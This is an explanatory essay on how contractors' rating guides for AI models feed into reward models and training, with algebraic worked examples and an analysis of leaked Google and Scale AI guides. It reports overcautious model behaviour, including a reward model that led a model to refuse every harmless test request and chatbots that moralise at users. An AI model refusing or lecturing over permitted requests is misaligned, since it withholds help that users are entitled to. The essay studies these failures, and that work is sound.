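# Contractors' Rating Instructions as the Working Specification of AI Models

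## Rating instructions and the path from rater to model

Companies that build AI models pay large numbers of people to compare, score, correct and write the models' responses. These raters, whom the companies also call annotators, labelers, evaluators or tutors, work from rating instructions, which are guides with the rules for judging or writing responses on a given project. Most of these guides are confidential, but since 2023 reporters have obtained many of them, including guides for Google's Gemini, Meta's chatbots, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some of the companies also publish documents about how their models should behave, so outsiders can now compare the two kinds of document and ask which of them training follows.

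One example of this rating work is a task for Microsoft's image editor. Cox (2026) reported on it for the technology news site 404 Media in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, and TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* describes the steps. A rater sees a request that a real user typed into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, along with the picture the user uploaded and two edited versions that Copilot produced. The rater picks the better edit, first considering whether Copilot made the requested change and left the rest of the picture alone. If the user asked for a cup on a table, for example, the cup should be the only difference. The rater also considers whether the result has visible defects and how good the image is overall.

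The instructions give raters little help with the vague word "overall." Raters read "Trust your intuition" and, for hard cases, "When in doubt go with your first impression." None of the four criteria concerns whether Copilot should have made the edit at all. Many of the requests were sexual, some of them about pictures of real women, and the raters still had to pick the better-executed edit. One complained on an internal message board about having to decide which model had produced the appropriate bust size. Another, given a set of eight upskirt photos, asked for an unsafe-content flag on the task. If Microsoft trains on these choices, training rewards the model for carrying out such edits well, and something else, such as a filter or a separate safety project, has to stop it from making them.

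The AI company decides what it wants people to judge. A vendor then supplies the raters, who may receive the company's guide, the vendor's own, or the vendor's reworking of the company's. For Copilot, at least one vendor is Prolific, which has its own guidelines about disturbing content from generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Users' Prompts and Uploaded Images Are Reviewed by Human Contractors* (2026) reproduces a passage that a rater had posted to colleagues. The project therefore has two sets of rules, and the rules about disturbing content don't determine which edit is rated better.

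Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, worked for the vendor Mercor, and a single OpenAI project can include more than ten thousand people. Some contractors only check the work of others. Under a separate guide, they may not use AI detection tools or tell the raters they check why they suspect them of using AI. A response therefore reflects one contractor's understanding of a rule and another's enforcement of it.

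### How ratings train a model

Raters become involved only after pretraining, in which a computer adjusts a language model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, whether a rant or a recipe, but has no strong tendency to answer questions helpfully.

The usual next step is training on demonstrations, which are example answers that a person wrote or corrected. The model still learns to predict the next word, but from a far smaller set of texts that show the behavior the company wants. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, uses the abbreviation in the title of a 46-page guide, "Air Galoshes Safety SFT". "Air Galoshes" is a codename, and "Safety SFT" indicates that the guide is for people who write safety answers for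 a model to imitate.

A Copilot rater chooses between two outputs that a model has already produced, whereas someone who writes a demonstration has only a request to work from and needs rules about when to refuse, how much to explain, and what tone to use when refusing. The model then learns to reproduce the answer, including its wording. It can therefore pick up a phrase that a guide recommends without anyone ever having compared that phrase with an alternative.

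Good answers take a long time to write, and most people find it easier to recognize a better answer than to produce one. Companies therefore also collect preference labels, which record that a rater judged one response better than another. The labels don't include the rater's reason, so two raters who choose the same edited image, one for its clean edges and the other just for its colors, produce identical labels.

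Training produces more responses than any company could have people judge, so companies train a second model, the reward model, on the raters' labels. The reward model takes a request and a response and returns a number. Its training raises the number for responses that raters chose and lowers it for responses they passed over. It can then score responses that no person has seen, so a few hundred thousand human choices can guide a model's training on many millions of its own responses.

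In reinforcement learning, the main model writes several responses to a request, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model does more of whatever scores well, whether or not anyone meant to favor it. Some methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the labels, which matter just as much in that case.

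The score can also come from a model grader, an AI model that scores responses against a written text in place of a human rater. The text may be general, such as a list of principles, or it may be a rubric. Unlike rating instructions, which cover a whole project, a rubric lists criteria for the answer to one task, often with points. For a request to summarize a rental contract, a rubric might give three points for the notice period and two for the deposit, and subtract four for a clause that the contract does not contain. Contractors write many of the rubrics, so their work can affect the reward even when nobody compares two responses. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, training may need neither a human rater nor a model grader.

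Companies also collect ratings that they do not train on. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), human testers compared answers from its models o3-pro and o3 in June 2025 and preferred o3-pro in every category of task. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists human evaluations, during and after training, as a way to monitor the model's progress. These testers may fill in the same form as raters whose choices are used to train a reward model. Their ratings can still affect a model, since a company that sees its new version lose may hold it back or change the next training run. But an employee makes that decision, and the rule the testers followed does not become part of the reward.

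The Copilot task could belong to either kind. TechSpot treats it as part of Microsoft's process for evaluating the model. Microsoft's spokesperson said only that the company uses customer data for purposes "including to improve our products", which would cover both. Prolific's business doesn't settle the question, because the firm offers human feedback for both preference tuning and benchmarks. Its *Human-centered evaluation for visual AI systems* advertises comparisons between versions of a model.

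### Published specifications in late 2026

A published specification is a public document in which a company says how its model should behave. OpenAI has had one, the Model Spec, since 2024. The newest version dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganized the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. It also dropped most of the rules on style, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

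Anthropic released a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document a crucial part of training. The current text, *Claude's Constitution*, gives the constitution "the final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The constitution applies to the general-access Claude models, and Anthropic says that some specialized models do not fully fit it.

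Anthropic wrote primarily for Claude, while OpenAI wrote mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains this choice and describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec leaves out the training recipe for any particular behavior and does not cover every distinction in the company's internal policies. OpenAI therefore says that unpublished texts exist beneath the public one, but the article does not say whether contractors' guides are among them.

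Google's approach is more procedural. Google (2026) describes expert reviews before a launch, model cards, and a mix of automated systems and human reviewers afterwards. Szczepanski (2026), in *Gemini*, contrasted this approach with Claude's constitution when Google's report came out in February. The Gemini Omni Flash card mentions "policies and desiderata" for the model, so Google has written down at least some of what it wants. The position of Meta, xAI and Microsoft is less clear. A leaked guide from one of them may show much of what the company wanted from its raters, but it can contradict a published specification only if the company has published one.

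### The operative specification and three claims about it

The operative specification is whatever determines which of two responses training rewards more, and it doesn't have to be a document. When a Copilot rater chooses between two images on first impression, the rater's taste is the operative specification for that pair if Microsoft trains on the choice.

People who argue that rating instructions are the "real" specification may mean any of three things, and an example from OpenAI's March 2026 post helps separate them. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, the model should write the plan, and a response that opens with ethical questions and makes the user justify the venture is a violation. Suppose raters working from a vendor's guide compare answers to the same request.

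The weakest claim, the influence claim, is that rating instructions affect what training rewards. It would hold if adding the line "prefer shorter plans" to a guide made the resulting reward favor shorter plans. The best support would be an experiment that changes only the instructions, though a company's statement that it trains on a project's ratings would also help. The claim fails for a project if its ratings are used only to evaluate the model, if its raters ignore the guide, or if the guide's effect on the ratings is lost before it reaches the reward.

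According to the gap-filling claim, rating instructions decide the cases that the published specification leaves open. For example, the Model Spec's tobacco example does not address whether a plan should have five headings or twelve, but a guide for raters might. OpenAI concedes the general point when it compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to supplement it. The October 2026 version dropped most of the style rules, so it presumably leaves more cases open than the previous version.

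When the specification leaves a case open, the rating guide does not necessarily fill the gap. The Model Spec once advised earlier models to show their work before answering a problem that needed calculation. OpenAI reports that later models learned to do so through reinforcement learning, so the behavior no longer depended on the advice. Evidence for the gap-filling claim has to include a case the specification leaves open, a rule for it in the guide, and a reward that follows the rule. It would weaken the claim if the reward in such cases followed something else, such as raters' own taste or a model grader given a different text.

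The strongest claim is that the rating instructions override the published specification where the two conflict. Suppose the vendor's guide required raters to favor the tobacco answer that begins with ethical questions. Establishing an override would require showing that the guide and the conflicting version of the Model Spec applied to the same model at the same time, that OpenAI trained on the ratings, and that the reward then favored the ethical questions. The claim would be refuted in that case if the reward followed the Model Spec anyway, perhaps because a model grader outweighed the raters.

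A finished model's bad behavior is weak evidence about the contractors' guides. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision, since OpenAI usually writes the document to be up to three months ahead of its models. Training may also teach the wrong thing by accident, and it cannot cover every situation. Finally, a model may apply what it learned to new situations in unintended ways. Contractors' guides could contribute to the accidental mistraining, but a model that lectures the tobacco entrepreneur might equally be doing so for any of the other three reasons.

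The companies' stated intentions do not settle the matter either. Anthropic aims for consistency with its constitution, and OpenAI says it treats training that teaches behavior contrary to the Model Spec as a serious bug. A conflicting rating guide would show that the intention had not reached the vendor, but not which behavior was rewarded in training. A leaked rule that contradicts a published one therefore does not, on its own, establish the influence claim, let alone the override claim.

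### How the documents became public

For the Copilot story, Cox had internal instruction guides, real prompts and pictures, and message-board conversations, and spoke to a person who works on the prompts. 404 Media withheld the person's name because contractors aren't allowed to talk to the press. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used internal documents and a similar source to describe how hundreds of contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

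Other documents were open to anyone with the link. Scale AI ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs, and in June 2025 Business Insider reported that it had reviewed 85 of them, totaling thousands of pages. Ticong (2025) summarized the findings in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The files included at least seven confidential manuals for work on Google's chatbot, standards for expressive speech in Meta's chatbot, and material from at least ten xAI projects. Spreadsheets listed raters' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". The report came weeks after Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not reply.

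Documents obtained in these ways have limits as evidence. Reporters publish the lines that make a story, so a striking instruction like "Trust your intuition" may have appeared among pages of dull, precise ones. Anyone with the link could edit some of the Scale AI files, so a given sentence may not be the client's, or even Scale AI's.

Rating guides are hard to compare with published specifications without knowing their dates, because both change. The exposed Google manuals concerned Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, so they were probably more than a year old when Business Insider read them. OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. In October 2025, it added a section against language that could foster emotional reliance on the model. A guide from that summer that favored great warmth toward lonely users may have filled a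 gap in the Model Spec in August and broken a rule by November, and readers can't tell which applies if the guide is undated.

Codenames hide the client. Scale AI tried to anonymize its Google projects but did so inconsistently, so some files still carried Google's branding. A title like "Air Galoshes Safety SFT" identifies neither a company nor a model, and readers who don't know the client can't tell which published specification to compare with the guide.

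A guide records what a company or its vendor wanted from raters, but what happened to the ratings afterwards is the hardest thing to establish. The client knows whether the resulting labels trained a reward model, measured a finished product or went unused, but the raters often do not.

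## How a rule for raters turns into a reward

When a company does train an AI model on a project's ratings, some short algebra shows how much one line in the rating guide can change the model. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that people also use to rank chess players and sports teams.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a score. The chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

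P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, or rewards, of two responses to the same request, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A gap r(A) − r(B) of 0 gives 50%, a gap of +2 gives 88%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with the other response's reward.

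Suppose a user asks how to work out the odds in poker for a game with friends. Answer A explains the odds. Answer B gives the same explanation and adds a paragraph about gambling addiction. A share p of raters choose A. Training the reward model on this pair means finding the gap d = r(A) − r(B) that makes the raters' choices most probable, which is the gap with the lowest value of

loss(d) = −p·ln σ(d) − (1 − p)·ln σ(−d)

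where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so σ(d) = p, and solving for d gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that a rater chooses A, so a well-fitted reward gap equals the log-odds of the raters' choices. If 60% of raters choose A, the gap is 0.41, and if 99% do, it is 4.6. The gap depends on the share of raters who chose A, not on how much better they thought A was.

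### From the reward to the model's answers

Reinforcement learning pushes the main model toward high-scoring responses, but companies usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the main model may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. Training then tries to maximize

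average of r(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, y is a response, π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes it, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model does. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses. The company sets β, the penalty per unit of drift.

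The best possible π has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, and this requires r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same number for every response. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to" (the probabilities still have to add up to 1), and exp(x) is e to the power x. Under the formula, for two answers A and B, the trained model's odds of writing A instead of B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

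Real training only approximates this optimum. Rafailov and colleagues introduced a method that aims at the same optimum without a reward model, so the formula covers it too. The formula also accounts for rules for people who write demonstrations. The starting model has usually learned from demonstrations already, so a guide for the people who write them changes π₀, while a guide for people who compare answers changes r.

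All the numbers in the three examples that follow are invented.

The first example is a rule about tone. Without it, 45% of raters choose poker answer A, the one without the lecture. The company then tells raters to prefer answers that don't moralize, and the share rises to 85%. (A leaked guide for Google's chatbot has a rule on preachiness.) The reward gap moves from ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20 to ln(0.85/0.15) = +1.73. The table shows the effect at β = 1, counting only these two answers, on a starting model that wrote A half the time and on one that wrote it a fifth of the time.

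| Raters choosing A | Reward gap | Model's odds of A multiplied by | Model writes A, starting from 50% | Model writes A, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (no rule) | −0.20 | 0.82 | 45% | 17% |
| 85% (tone rule) | +1.73 | 5.67 | 85% | 59% |

At β = 1, a model that starts out writing A half the time ends up matching the raters' split exactly. With a weaker drift penalty of β = 0.5, the same ratings produce a model that writes A 97% of the time under the rule and 40% without it.

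Not every rater has to follow the rule, either. Suppose some raters always apply it and the rest still choose A 45% of the time. Then 73% of raters must apply the rule to bring A's share to 85%, but only about 9% must apply it to bring A's share to 50%. When raters are almost evenly split, a few who follow the rule can change which answer earns more reward.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many companies also take a majority vote among raters before they fit the reward model. This makes the gap larger. If five raters judge each such pair independently and each has an 85% chance of choosing A, the majority chooses A 97% of the time, and the fitted gap is +3.60 instead of +1.73. The log-odds in the formula are those of the labels used in training, which may differ from those of individual raters.

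### Raters working outside their expertise

A rule about who gives ratings can also change the reward. In the second example, a user asks about a rare heart drug, and raters compare a correct but dry answer with a fluent but wrong one. Experts choose the correct answer 90% of the time, while non-experts, who can judge the prose but not the pharmacology, choose it 35% of the time.

With experts only, the gap in favor of the correct answer is ln(0.90/0.10) = +2.20. Now suppose that the guide forbids raters to skip tasks they don't understand, as a guide for Google's raters did, and that only 20% of the people who get this task are experts. The pooled share choosing the correct answer is

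0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.46

and the gap is ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16. Training now favors the wrong answer, though no line in the guide asks for wrong answers and every rater may have done an honest job. In general, if the share of experts is s, the pooled share is 0.35 + 0.55s. It falls below one half, and the gap changes sign, once s is below 0.15/0.55, or about 27%.

The company can reverse the damage by recording which ratings come from non-experts and dropping them before training. Suppose non-experts must tick a box marked "no domain knowledge." If they all do, only the experts' choices remain and the gap returns to +2.20. If half do, experts make up a third of the remaining raters, 53% of the remaining choices favor the correct answer, and the gap is +0.13. The gap is positive as long as more than a third of non-experts tick the box. But if only a project manager sees the ticks and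 the ratings stay in the training data, the gap remains −0.16.

A company could also estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to labels from the more reliable ones. *REALM* (2026) does this, and one of its test settings includes one reliable rater and two whose answers are nearly random.

Real experts and crowdworkers disagree less often than the invented ones. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the two groups' labels on the same items in MultiPref, a public dataset, and found that they picked opposite winners on 9.2% of items. Yet both groups ranked the competing AI models in the same order. A company that uses ratings only to compare finished models might therefore never notice a problem, but a reward model learns from each item, so it would learn from the reversed labels too.

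### Ratings combined with a grader

The third example adds a model grader, which scores the poker answers against the company's published specification. Suppose that the published text requires a warning about addiction whenever gambling comes up. Raters under the tone rule still favor A by +1.73. The grader favors B, so its gap is −1.0. The company gives the human ratings a weight of 0.3 and the grader a weight of 0.7:

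0.3 × 1.73 + 0.7 × (−1.0) = −0.18

The lecture earns more, and the published text wins, although 85% of raters preferred the other answer.

With these gaps, the human ratings would need a weight above about 37% to reverse the result. At a weight of 0.3, they would need a gap above 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so more than 91% of raters would have to choose A. The size of the grader's gap matters just as much, and it depends on the scoring design. When the grader uses a rubric, its score is usually a weighted sum over the criteria, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). Doubling the points for the warning could double the gap without changing a word of the specification.

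OpenAI has built a reward of roughly this kind. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes starting with the score from a reward model trained on people's judgments of helpfulness, then adding a weighted sum of an AI grader's verdicts on small statements, such as whether the response contains an apology or criticizes the user's morals. In the main experiments, a program fitted the weights so that the total would rank sample responses in the order a written policy required. The policy therefore largely prevails when it conflicts with the helpfulness score.

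Mu and colleagues also tried adding their grader to flawed reward models. One had been trained on human safety labels and led to a model that refused too many harmless requests; adding the grader cut those refusals by 16%. Another had been trained on outdated safety labels, and adding the grader cut those refusals by 10% and improved safety. In both cases, a written text moved a model away from the behavior that human labels had trained into it, but the text was an internal policy for the experiment, not a published specification.

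Weights don't reliably predict which signal dominates. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often pursues the easier one whatever the weights. A tone rule is probably easier to satisfy than a demand for correct pharmacology, so a weight of 0.3 on tone might influence the model more than it appears to.

The training algorithm also affects how strongly a reward pushes the model. A popular one, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each request, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. With only two responses in the group, the better one always gets +0.71 and the worse one −0.71, however large the gap between them. A difference of −0.18 would then push the model exactly as hard as a difference of −1.8.

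Liu and colleagues recommend a gate for goals that have to come first, so that the easier reward counts only if the harder one reaches a set threshold. If the poker answers had to pass the specification check before the human score counted, Answer A would fail and get no reward for its popularity with raters.

### What a single shared preference leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters share one underlying taste and that their disagreements are noise. This does little harm when there are only two answers, because the gap between their rewards summarizes the vote. But when there are three answers and the raters' tastes really differ, the reward can rank two answers in the opposite order from the vote.

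A third poker answer, M, could include a one-sentence reminder to set a spending limit. In this example, whose numbers are again invented, 60% of raters rank the answers A, M, B, and the other 40%, who want some warning, rank them M, B, A. So 60% of raters prefer A to each of the other answers. Yet if raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts M above A by about 0.31, because every rater prefers M to B and 40% rank A last.

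Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that rewards fitted this way follow the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is its average share of the vote against the other candidates: 70% for M, 60% for A and 20% for B. Halpern and colleagues observe that the rule rewards broad acceptability and can favor bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate. If the company instead takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting, A comes first, because it wins both of its contests. The raters, the guide and the choices are the same in both cases, so whoever processed the data picked the winner, perhaps without knowing it.

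Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. In the heart-drug example it is the rater's expertise, but it can also be the guide the rater follows. The Anthropic dataset they tested combined comparisons by raters told to favor helpful, honest answers with comparisons by raters told to favor answers that didn't go along with harmful requests. A reward model trained on both sets learns one score from two sets of rules, with no label to show which set applied. A company that pools projects from several vendors does the same thing on a larger scale, and the resulting reward may match none of the guides.

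The reward also omits how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers are mostly well off. Most say they don't want to see information about a grant for low-income students. The reward then favors leaving it out, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who needed the money. Better statistics can't recover information the labels lack. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a company can't tell from pairwise choices alone what types of raters made them, and would need rankings of three or more responses.

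A reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so fitting one comparison affects how it fits others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a simple (linear) reward model can score one response higher even when every rater prefers the other. Later work extended the theorem to richer models. It shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. Still, even if raters follow a guide perfectly, the resulting reward may not be the one the guide's writer intended.

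Whether lost disagreement is a defect depends on what raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, supplying independent evidence, and exercising some authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI's researchers took the first view in a 2022 paper that Coyne quotes: "we are aligning to our preferences". On that view, the 15% who chose the poker lecture despite the tone rule made mistakes, and it is right to average them away. If raters are meant to represent the public, the result should also reflect what those 15% preferred.

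### What each claim requires

The examples fit into one line. For two answers A and B,

total gap = w·ln(p / (1 − p)) + s

where p is the share of raters who choose A, w is the weight of their ratings in training, and s is what every other signal adds for or against A. A leaked guide contains a rule but none of these three numbers.

The influence claim requires that the ratings enter training (w > 0) and that enough raters follow the rule to change p. The rule can influence the model even if the answer raters prefer earns less total reward. In the third example, the total gap without the tone rule would have been 0.3 × (−0.20) − 0.7 = −0.76. The rule moved it to −0.18, so the lecture still earned more. But at β = 1, a model that was equally likely to write either answer before training would write the one without the lecture 46% of the time instead of 32%.

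For a rule to shape the reward, raters also have to see pairs in which the rule makes a difference. Mu and colleagues learned this with their own human-labeled comparison model. They had told raters to collect varied responses to each request but hadn't specified how often a harmless request should come with an example of a needless refusal. Because of this omission, only a third of the harmless requests had one. The resulting model refused every harmless request in the test set, although the safety labels were only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers added the missing refusals by hand, and the next model no longer refused them all.

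The gap-filling claim requires that s be too small to settle a choice the published specification leaves open, and that the guide settle it. If 65% of raters would have chosen A anyway, a rule that raises the share to 85% strengthens an existing preference. The rise from 45% to 85% changes the sign of the preference, from against A to in favor of it.

Some guides leave most judgments to the raters. In an early Anthropic project that Coyne discusses, the researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Mu and colleagues saw something similar in one of their experiments, where some raters favored answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was no use to people outside the US. The researchers blamed underspecified instructions, which left raters to fall back on their own biases.

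For the override claim to hold, all the conditions for influence must be met and the guide must actually conflict with the published text, so that s is negative where the guide favors A. The human part of the sum, w·ln(p/(1 − p)), must then outweigh everything that counts against A. With the weights in the third example, more than 91% of raters would have to choose A. If 45% of those who ignore the rule choose A anyway, about 84% of raters would have to apply it, compared with 9% to close the gap when ratings were the only signal. If there is a gate that answer A cannot pass, A would lose even if every rater applied the rule. If the company has no grader for the published text and nothing else in training represents it, s may be close to zero, and a bare majority of raters could override the specification without anyone at the company having decided that they should.

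## Leaked instructions for Google's Gemini

Google has twice told reporters that its contractors' ratings do not "directly impact" its algorithms, but its technical reports list human preference data among the material it trains Gemini on. How much the leaked instructions reveal about Gemini depends on whether both statements can be true.

The instructions come from two vendors, GlobalLogic and Scale AI. GlobalLogic is an outsourcing firm owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Its raters work on Gemini and on AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for a Guardian investigation in September 2025. The sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduces it in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. According to Bansal's sources, GlobalLogic began in 2023 with 25 "super raters",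 who had more specialized knowledge than its generalist raters. That group grew to almost 2,000 before layoffs in 2025 left about 1,500 raters of both kinds. Scale AI ran projects for Google through its freelance platform, Outlier.

### The rule against skipping

In December 2024, GlobalLogic told the people rating Gemini's answers that Google had changed their instructions. TechCrunch obtained the guidelines and first reported the change. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the old and new wording. Raters were previously supposed to skip any prompt for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)." The new text read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field.

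According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, raters could now skip a task only if it lacked something essential, such as the full prompt or the response, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. A rater with no scientific background could no longer skip a niche question about cardiology. One contractor objected in an internal message that the point of skipping had been to get the task to someone better qualified.

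Google's raters had worked outside their expertise before. According to a July 2023 Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023), people rating Bard, Gemini's predecessor, assessed answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise, sometimes within three minutes. GlobalLogic's raters were later able to skip such tasks, until the 2024 rule removed that option.

Google defended the new wording by saying it wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood. Someone who knows no cardiology can still tell whether an answer is badly formatted. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) found this largely convincing, since an answer has many qualities besides technical correctness.

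Whether the defense works depends on the form that raters fill in. If the form scores formatting and truthfulness separately, and Google uses only the formatting score from raters who added the note, the rule does little harm. But if raters must also choose the better answer overall, a choice based on formatting counts as a preference for everything in that answer, including the dose. If enough raters are non-experts, the reward can then favor the wrong answer, as the heart-drug example showed. None of the reports on the rule establishes what Google did with the notes.

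Raters also seem to have been asked to judge more than the parts they understood. A super rater on the US West Coast told the Guardian in 2025 that he got several questions a day he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently been told to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he knew nothing about either subject. He is only one rater, but Google's explanation suggested that people without the relevant expertise wouldn't have to check accuracy.

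Google also pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, as a check on accuracy. The benchmark measures whether an answer is faithful to a document the user supplied. It can catch a model that misquotes a patient leaflet, but it can't check the answer when a user asks about a dose without attaching a document.

If Google trains on the ratings, the no-skip rule bears on the influence claim and could also support the gap-filling claim. Google's published safety policies for Gemini prohibit medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, but they don't specify who decides whether an answer does. The rule gives part of that decision to contractors who aren't qualified to make it. This isn't an override, because Google hasn't publicly promised that experts will judge medical answers. Still, training could reward advice that the policies forbid, even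 though the rating guide doesn't contradict them.

### Repeated and generated content

The second GlobalLogic document, a copy of which the Guardian saw, is a set of new safety guidelines that raters received in April 2025. Under these guidelines, Gemini could repeat hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore or lies without committing a safety violation, provided that it hadn't generated the content itself. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas who had rated Google's AI products since March 2024, described the same change, saying that responses that had been unacceptable a year earlier were now "perfectly permissible." The model once could not use racial slurs, stereotypes or pornographic text at all, she said, but since February it had been allowed to repeat them if the user had typed them first.

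Google replied that its policies on hate speech had not changed. But The Guardian noted that Google had added an exceptions clause to its public policy on generative AI in December 2024. The newspaper said the clause "seems to codify" the distinction between repeating hateful material and generating it.

The exceptions clause in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is a poor match for the raters' guideline. The policy tells users not to generate or distribute content that facilitates hatred, harassment, violence or pornography, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". These exceptions depend on the purpose of the content, whereas the raters' guideline depends on who wrote the words first.

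Both the guideline and the exceptions clause allow Gemini to summarize and quote a racist leaflet from the 1930s that a historian pastes in. If a teenager types a slur and asks Gemini to put it in a birthday message to a classmate, the guideline lets the model repeat the slur, though nothing in the exceptions clause would excuse it. When a novelist asks for a bigoted character's dialogue without supplying any, the artistic exception might cover the request, but a rater following the guideline would have to mark newly written hate speech as a violation.

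Google's description of the clause also makes it unlikely that the clause loosened the practice. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google announced that the update introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement of the existing ones. If that is right, and if Sawyer is right that the verdicts changed in February, then raters received a different interpretation of the clause.

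The safety policies for the model itself are a closer comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes their aim as preventing Google's models from "generating harmful content", and lists six kinds, including hate speech, harassment and sexually explicit content. The Gemini 2.5 technical report, from the summer after the guideline, has nearly the same list. A language model produces a quoted slur the same way it produces every other word, so technically it generates the slur, although in ordinary usage someone who quotes a slur hasn't generated it. The published text doesn't specify which sense of "generating" applies, but the raters' guideline does.

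Of the leaked Google documents, this one is therefore the best candidate for a rating instruction that fills a gap in the policy. If it did fill a gap, Google and Sawyer could both be telling the truth, because the policy kept its wording while the rule for applying it changed. The guideline would be an override only if Google's policy had always counted repetition as generation. Sawyer's memory of the earlier practice suggests that it had, but an earlier rating guide may have filled the same gap more strictly.

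The guideline would also have a narrower effect on a reward than "Gemini may now repeat slurs" suggests, because it doesn't tell raters to prefer answers that repeat them. If one summary of the historian's leaflet quotes the slur and another replaces it with asterisks, the first is a violation under the stricter practice and presumably loses. Under the new guideline neither is a violation, so raters would compare the two on accuracy and style. The change matters most if, in Google's reward, any safety violation cancels the rest of the score.

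It's also unclear whether these verdicts went into a reward. Sawyer's work had shifted from rating summaries to flagging violent and sexually explicit output for removal. Google could use such flags to adjust a filter or count violations without training Gemini on them. We can't tell from the finished product either, because Google enforces its content policies through safety filters and conditional system instructions outside the model, as well as through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, a filter could block a slur that the model hadn't been trained to avoid.

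### Project Mint and preachy answers

Outlier's Project Mint was about tone. Business Insider's *Is your chatbot judging you?* (July 10, 2025) described its documents, in which the word "preach" appears 123 times. In them, an answer is preachy if the model "nudges/urges the user to change their point of view", presumes bad intent, passes judgment on the user or pushes an opinion nobody asked for. Raters gave the lowest scores to answers that fit the description "very preachy, judgemental, or assumes bad intent." A company can turn such scores into preference labels by pairing two answers to the same prompt and marking the higher-scoring one as preferred.

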